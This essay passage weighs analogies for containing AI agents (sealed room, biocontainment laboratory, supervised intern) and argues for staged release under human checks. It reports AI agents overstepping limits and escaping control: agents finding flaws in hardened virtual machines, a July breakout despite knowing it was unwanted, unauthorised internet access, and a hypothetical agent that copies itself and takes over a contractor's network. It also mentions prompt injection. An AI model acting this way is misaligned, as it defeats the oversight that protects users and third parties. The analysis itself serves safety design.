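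How much benefit remains depends on how much checking people still have to do. Gallifant and colleagues measured this in a randomised study in which 17 research staff reviewed notes with and without the AI's suggestions. The suggestions cut the median time per note from 428 seconds to 242, less than half the saving that full automation could have achieved. The share of notes with every current severity grade correct rose from 19.4% to 25.9%. For this task, "most of the benefit" overstates the labour saved but is a fair description of the improvement in accuracy.

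Critics can object that the most valuable uses often fall in the last group. A bank wants to stop fraud, and a list of yesterday's frauds is much less useful. Companies sell agents on the promise that they will finish a job without waiting for someone to copy the results into the live system. The objection is plausible, although it is hard to compare usefulness between a hospital ward and a bank. Medical research and sepsis alerts are also valuable, and neither requires giving the AI any power to act.

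The objection is strongest against the absolute version of the proposal, in which the AI never leaves the sandbox. Staged release avoids that problem by giving up some of the protection. Once an AI acts on the live system, P1 no longer applies, and safety depends on limited access and on checks fast enough for the task. For instance, the clinic's booking agent could be allowed to fill empty appointments but not to cancel existing ones. A mistake might then give a patient the wrong time, but it could not cancel anyone else's appointment.

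## The comparisons tested: sealed room, laboratory, new employee

People often argue for the proposal by comparing the AI to a clerk locked in a room with photocopies, a virus in a high-containment laboratory, or a new employee without a full set of keys. For example, the clinic's booking agent, which may fill empty appointments but not cancel existing ones, works under much the same rules as a new receptionist. A good comparison can make the conclusion seem obvious before anyone has examined the premises.

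### When a comparison is a good argument

An argument from analogy takes two things that are alike in known ways and concludes that a further feature of one probably belongs to the other too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) warns against judging such arguments by counting similarities, because many similarities are irrelevant to the conclusion. It describes a better test from the philosopher Paul Bartha. The similarities must have a clear connection to the further feature in the familiar case, and no critical difference may break that connection in the new case.

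British courts have reasoned this way about careless manufacturers. In 1932 the House of Lords held a drinks maker liable to a customer who fell ill because of a dead snail in a bottle of ginger beer. The maker could have foreseen the harm, and the customer could not inspect the drink. A later court applied the principle to engineers whose careless repair made a lift collapse. But another court refused to apply it to a workman hurt by a faulty crane, because he could examine the crane and knew of its defects. A crane is much more like a lift than a bottle of ginger beer is, but that did not affect who was liable.

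A difference between AI and the thing it is compared to can ruin one argument without affecting another. A reader made this point in the comments on *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*, an essay against comparing AI with pathogens. It is a good reason to test each comparison against particular premises. According to textbooks, a conclusion is also stronger when several analogies support it, but that helps less here because the three comparisons mostly support different premises.

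### The sealed room with photocopies

Suppose the clinic locks a temporary clerk in a room with photocopies of its patient files. He can scribble on the photocopies or shred them without changing the originals in the filing cabinet, because they are separate objects. A snapshot on a separate machine is likewise separate from the original data, so the comparison is a good argument for P1. Its great strength is that it requires no assumptions about the clerk, since even a malicious genius couldn't change the originals by writing on the photocopies.

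The comparison fails for anything whose copy works as well as the original. A copied password, for example, gives the same access as the original. The comparison also makes theft look harder than it is. At ten pages per patient, photocopies of 100,000 files would take a million sheets and weigh about five tonnes, while a digital copy would fit on a drive small enough to carry in a pocket.

The comparison is much weaker for P2. A brick wall holds because it is too strong to break by hand, and knowing how it was built is little help to the person behind it. A software wall consists of instructions, and an occupant that understands software can search them for a mistake. If it finds one, that wall and every other wall running the same code may fail immediately. OpenAI's agents found such mistakes in hardened virtual machines when the company told them to look. This difference is critical in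 Bartha's sense because it affects the feature that makes the room secure.

A small, well-tested barrier may have very few flaws for an occupant to exploit. But the reason for confidence is then the testing, and comparing the barrier to a sealed room gives no further reason.

Physical separation can fail too. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in June 2010, reached the air-gapped computers of Iran's Natanz nuclear site and is widely believed to have done substantial damage there. However, this was an attack from outside rather than an escape.

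The locked-room comparison also draws attention to the occupant and away from the files, even though a letter among them may contain a prompt injection. People fall for fraudulent letters too, so an AI agent differs from a human clerk here only in degree.

The rule of removing passwords and access tokens before sealing the sandbox still holds, because it doesn't depend on the sandbox being secure or on the agent ignoring malicious instructions it reads.

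### The high-containment laboratory

Laboratories that study dangerous pathogens use graded precautions. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) describes four risk groups, from agents that cause no disease in healthy adults to agents that often kill and usually have no treatment. The laboratories also have four safety levels. At level 3, staff enter through double doors and an airlock, lower air pressure inside makes air flow inwards, and filters clean the air before it leaves.

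A laboratory's safety level depends on a pathogen's risk group and on what the staff will do with it. The isolation an AI needs likewise depends on its job as well as its abilities.

The comparison supports P5, because researchers develop vaccines and diagnostic tests behind these barriers. It also supports a modest version of P2, that several barriers make an escape rarer. Past escapes from laboratories rule out the absolute version, that barriers prevent every escape.

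Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues (2023), in *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021*, found published reports of 309 people infected through laboratory work, eight of whom died. Procedural errors, such as poor technique or the wrong protective equipment, caused 69.3% of the infections. Pathogens from risk group 2 accounted for 81% of the infections, so most happened in ordinary laboratories.

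The 16 reported escapes are more relevant to high containment, because 12 of them involved risk group 3 pathogens and one involved a risk group 4 pathogen. Twelve of the 16 got beyond the laboratory's outer barrier. Of the 11 escapes with a reported cause, ten resulted from procedural errors and one from a damaged drain. In the worst case, a vaccine plant in Lanzhou, China, used expired disinfectant, and 10,528 people caught brucellosis, a bacterial disease.

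Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, list 70 reported leaks since 1901, of which 56 led to infections in the community and 29 to deaths. These figures can't show how often laboratories fail, because nobody knows how much work went on without an accident or how many accidents went unreported. The reports are better evidence of how laboratories fail. Dhawan and colleagues studied seven famous cases closely and found that safety concerns had often preceded the leaks.

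At a Soviet military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979, for example, somebody removed a clogged filter from an exhaust vent and nobody replaced it. The machines ran for several hours and released anthrax, which killed 66 people by the official count. Workers had already complained about clogged filters and neglected maintenance. Seven cases, chosen because researchers had already studied them thoroughly, can't show that warnings usually precede a leak. Still, OpenAI's staff also saw signs of trouble weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion. In both settings a routine mistake can disable a barrier without anyone noticing, so the comparison holds for human error.

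The main weakness of the laboratory comparison is that a pathogen doesn't plan. Suppose a laboratory door is open for one minute a day. A virus that drifts past once a day, at a random moment, has a 1 in 1,440 chance each day of finding it open, so it would take about four years on average to get through. An agent that tries the door every minute gets through on the first day. An agent may also know that it should stay inside. ChinaTechNews' *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) quotes Jeffrey Ladish, who directs the AI testing group Palisade Research, as saying of the July escape that the models understood OpenAI didn't want them to break out, "but they did it anyway".

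An AI's ability to plan therefore undermines any safety estimate that treats failures as chance events. Biologists can measure how many particles a filter stops and expect much the same result tomorrow, because particles don't plan ways around it. *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk* adds that pathogens attack bodies, which change little, while an AI could attack computer systems, infrastructure and institutions, few of which were built to withstand it. This second difference affects how much harm an escape could do more than whether the barriers hold.

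The best case for the laboratory comparison is that biologists have learned to contain organisms they don't fully understand. They assume that any barrier may fail and put another behind it. The same approach makes sense for AI, and if the AI can plan, that is a reason to use more barriers and make them less alike.

Laboratories may also be ahead in outside oversight. In *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (2026), a satire in defence of her own profession, the virologist Angela Rasmussen retells the AI companies' breaches as a series of virus leaks. She writes that virologists answer to institutional, local, federal and sometimes international rules, while AI companies regulate themselves. Laboratory oversight is patchier than this suggests. Garbuglia and colleagues report that 32 of the 34 African countries with a level 3 laboratory lack biosafety regulations, legislation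 or mandatory training. Few countries require laboratories to report accidents, according to Chatham House's *Laboratory accidents and biocontainment breaches*.

Canada does require it, and its system suggests that organisations should report every breach to someone outside, including breaches that did no harm. *Surveillance of laboratory exposures to human pathogens and toxins, Canada, 2024* (Tran, Gauthier and colleagues, 2025) counted 71 confirmed exposures, which affected 132 people. Only one led to a confirmed infection and two more to suspected ones. If Canada had collected only confirmed or suspected infections, it would have had three cases to learn from. The reports cited human factors, such as a slip or a shortcut, in 62% of exposures. Half of the reports reached the authorities within five days, whereas OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion eight weeks after its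 staff first saw an agent on the internet without permission.

### The new employee with limited access

The most familiar of the three comparisons is Osmani's intern, who gets a test environment instead of the administrator's password. An employer limits a new employee's access to cap the damage from a mistake while the early work provides evidence of how the later work will go. The employee also has a reason to be careful, because they could lose the job or face a lawsuit.

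The cap on damage applies fully to an agent, so the comparison supports P3. It also partly supports P4 and P5, because a manager inspects a beginner's work and gives more responsibility to one who does well. Fortune (2026) argues for treating an agent like an intern, with a manager who provides context, checks the work closely, corrects mistakes and gradually widens the agent's duties. The article credits the "AI intern" analogy to Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton business school. Its argument is the most persuasive defence of the comparison, because it recommends a way of managing the agent and doesn't require the agent to resemble a person in other respects.

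Personal accountability doesn't carry over from a new employee to an AI. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites two cases in which the company has to answer for its AI. In a 2024 Canadian case, a tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. California's lawsuit of 16 November 2026 accuses OpenAI of developing and testing highly capable models without adequate safeguards.

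That is much like employment, where the employer often pays for a worker's mistakes. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that American agency law can make an employer liable for negligence in choosing, training or supervising someone, and lawmakers could write a similar rule for AI agents. Such a rule would give the clinic a strong reason to be careful, but it would give the agent no reason unless its training had already made it careful.

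Liability can also fall on the wrong person. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which the nearest human operator is blamed despite having had little control. At the clinic, that operator might be the receptionist who approved 200 changes that afternoon.

Speed is another critical difference, because supervising new employees relies on someone noticing a mistake before it spreads. An employee who enters a wrong phone number every two minutes will have spoiled 30 records by the time a manager checks after an hour. In the same hour, an agent that makes one wrong change a second will have spoiled 3,600, and twenty copies of it will have spoiled 72,000, which is most of the clinic's database.

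Copies also tend to share their faults. Suppose the clinic hires 1,000 temporary workers, each with an independent 1% chance of misunderstanding an instruction. About ten will get it wrong, and the other 990 may notice. If the clinic instead runs 1,000 copies of one agent, and there is a 1% chance that the underlying model misreads the instruction, then usually no copy gets it wrong, but one time in a hundred they all do. The average number of mistakes is ten in both cases, but only the copies can realistically all fail at once, leaving nobody to object. Real copies fall between these extremes. Most of OpenAI's agents took no part in the July attack, although many of those that did shared the same model.

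Even the number of workers may be unclear. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, imagine a man in 2030 who lets an agent speed up his home internet. The agent starts 17 copies of itself and brings in other companies' agents. Three months later the FBI arrives, because his network has been using a defence contractor's connection. Some of the agents no longer exist, and none of the others admits to the decision. Arbel and colleagues ask whether the original and its copies are one agent or eighteen, which matters if the law is to penalise the right one.

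They propose a new kind of company, owned by people and run by AIs, which could own property and therefore lose it. This would supply some of what the comparison lacks, but only if the agents in charge have stable goals and respond to losing money as a firm would. Blycha and colleagues would instead register every agent to an identified person or company. They also cite a warning from Anthropic's researchers that models may be able to copy themselves without access to a data centre. If so, some copies might never appear on a register.

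The comparison can even do harm by changing how people review the work. BCG's *Why You Shouldn't Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026) summarises the consulting firm's study of more than 1,200 managers. When the researchers presented the AI as an employee, managers found 18% fewer errors. The share of accountability assigned to individuals fell by 9 percentage points, and the share assigned to the AI rose by 8. If error detection fell by the same proportion at the clinic, reviewers who had caught 90% of harmful changes would catch about 74%, and the number reaching the live database each year would rise from 146 to about 383. The study tested managers, not clinic staff, so the size of the effect may differ. Matthew Kropp, who co-wrote the study, doesn't oppose using AI agents. He wants companies to define the agents' roles clearly and keep people answerable for mistakes, as Fortune (2026)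 reported in May.

Staged release meets these objections if a named person approves each step and the limit covers all the copies together. The clinic's manager could let the booking agent and its copies make 50 bookings in total before somebody checks them, and raise the limit to 500 once several checks have found no errors. When the supplier replaces the model, the manager should return the limit to 50, because the good record was the old model's.
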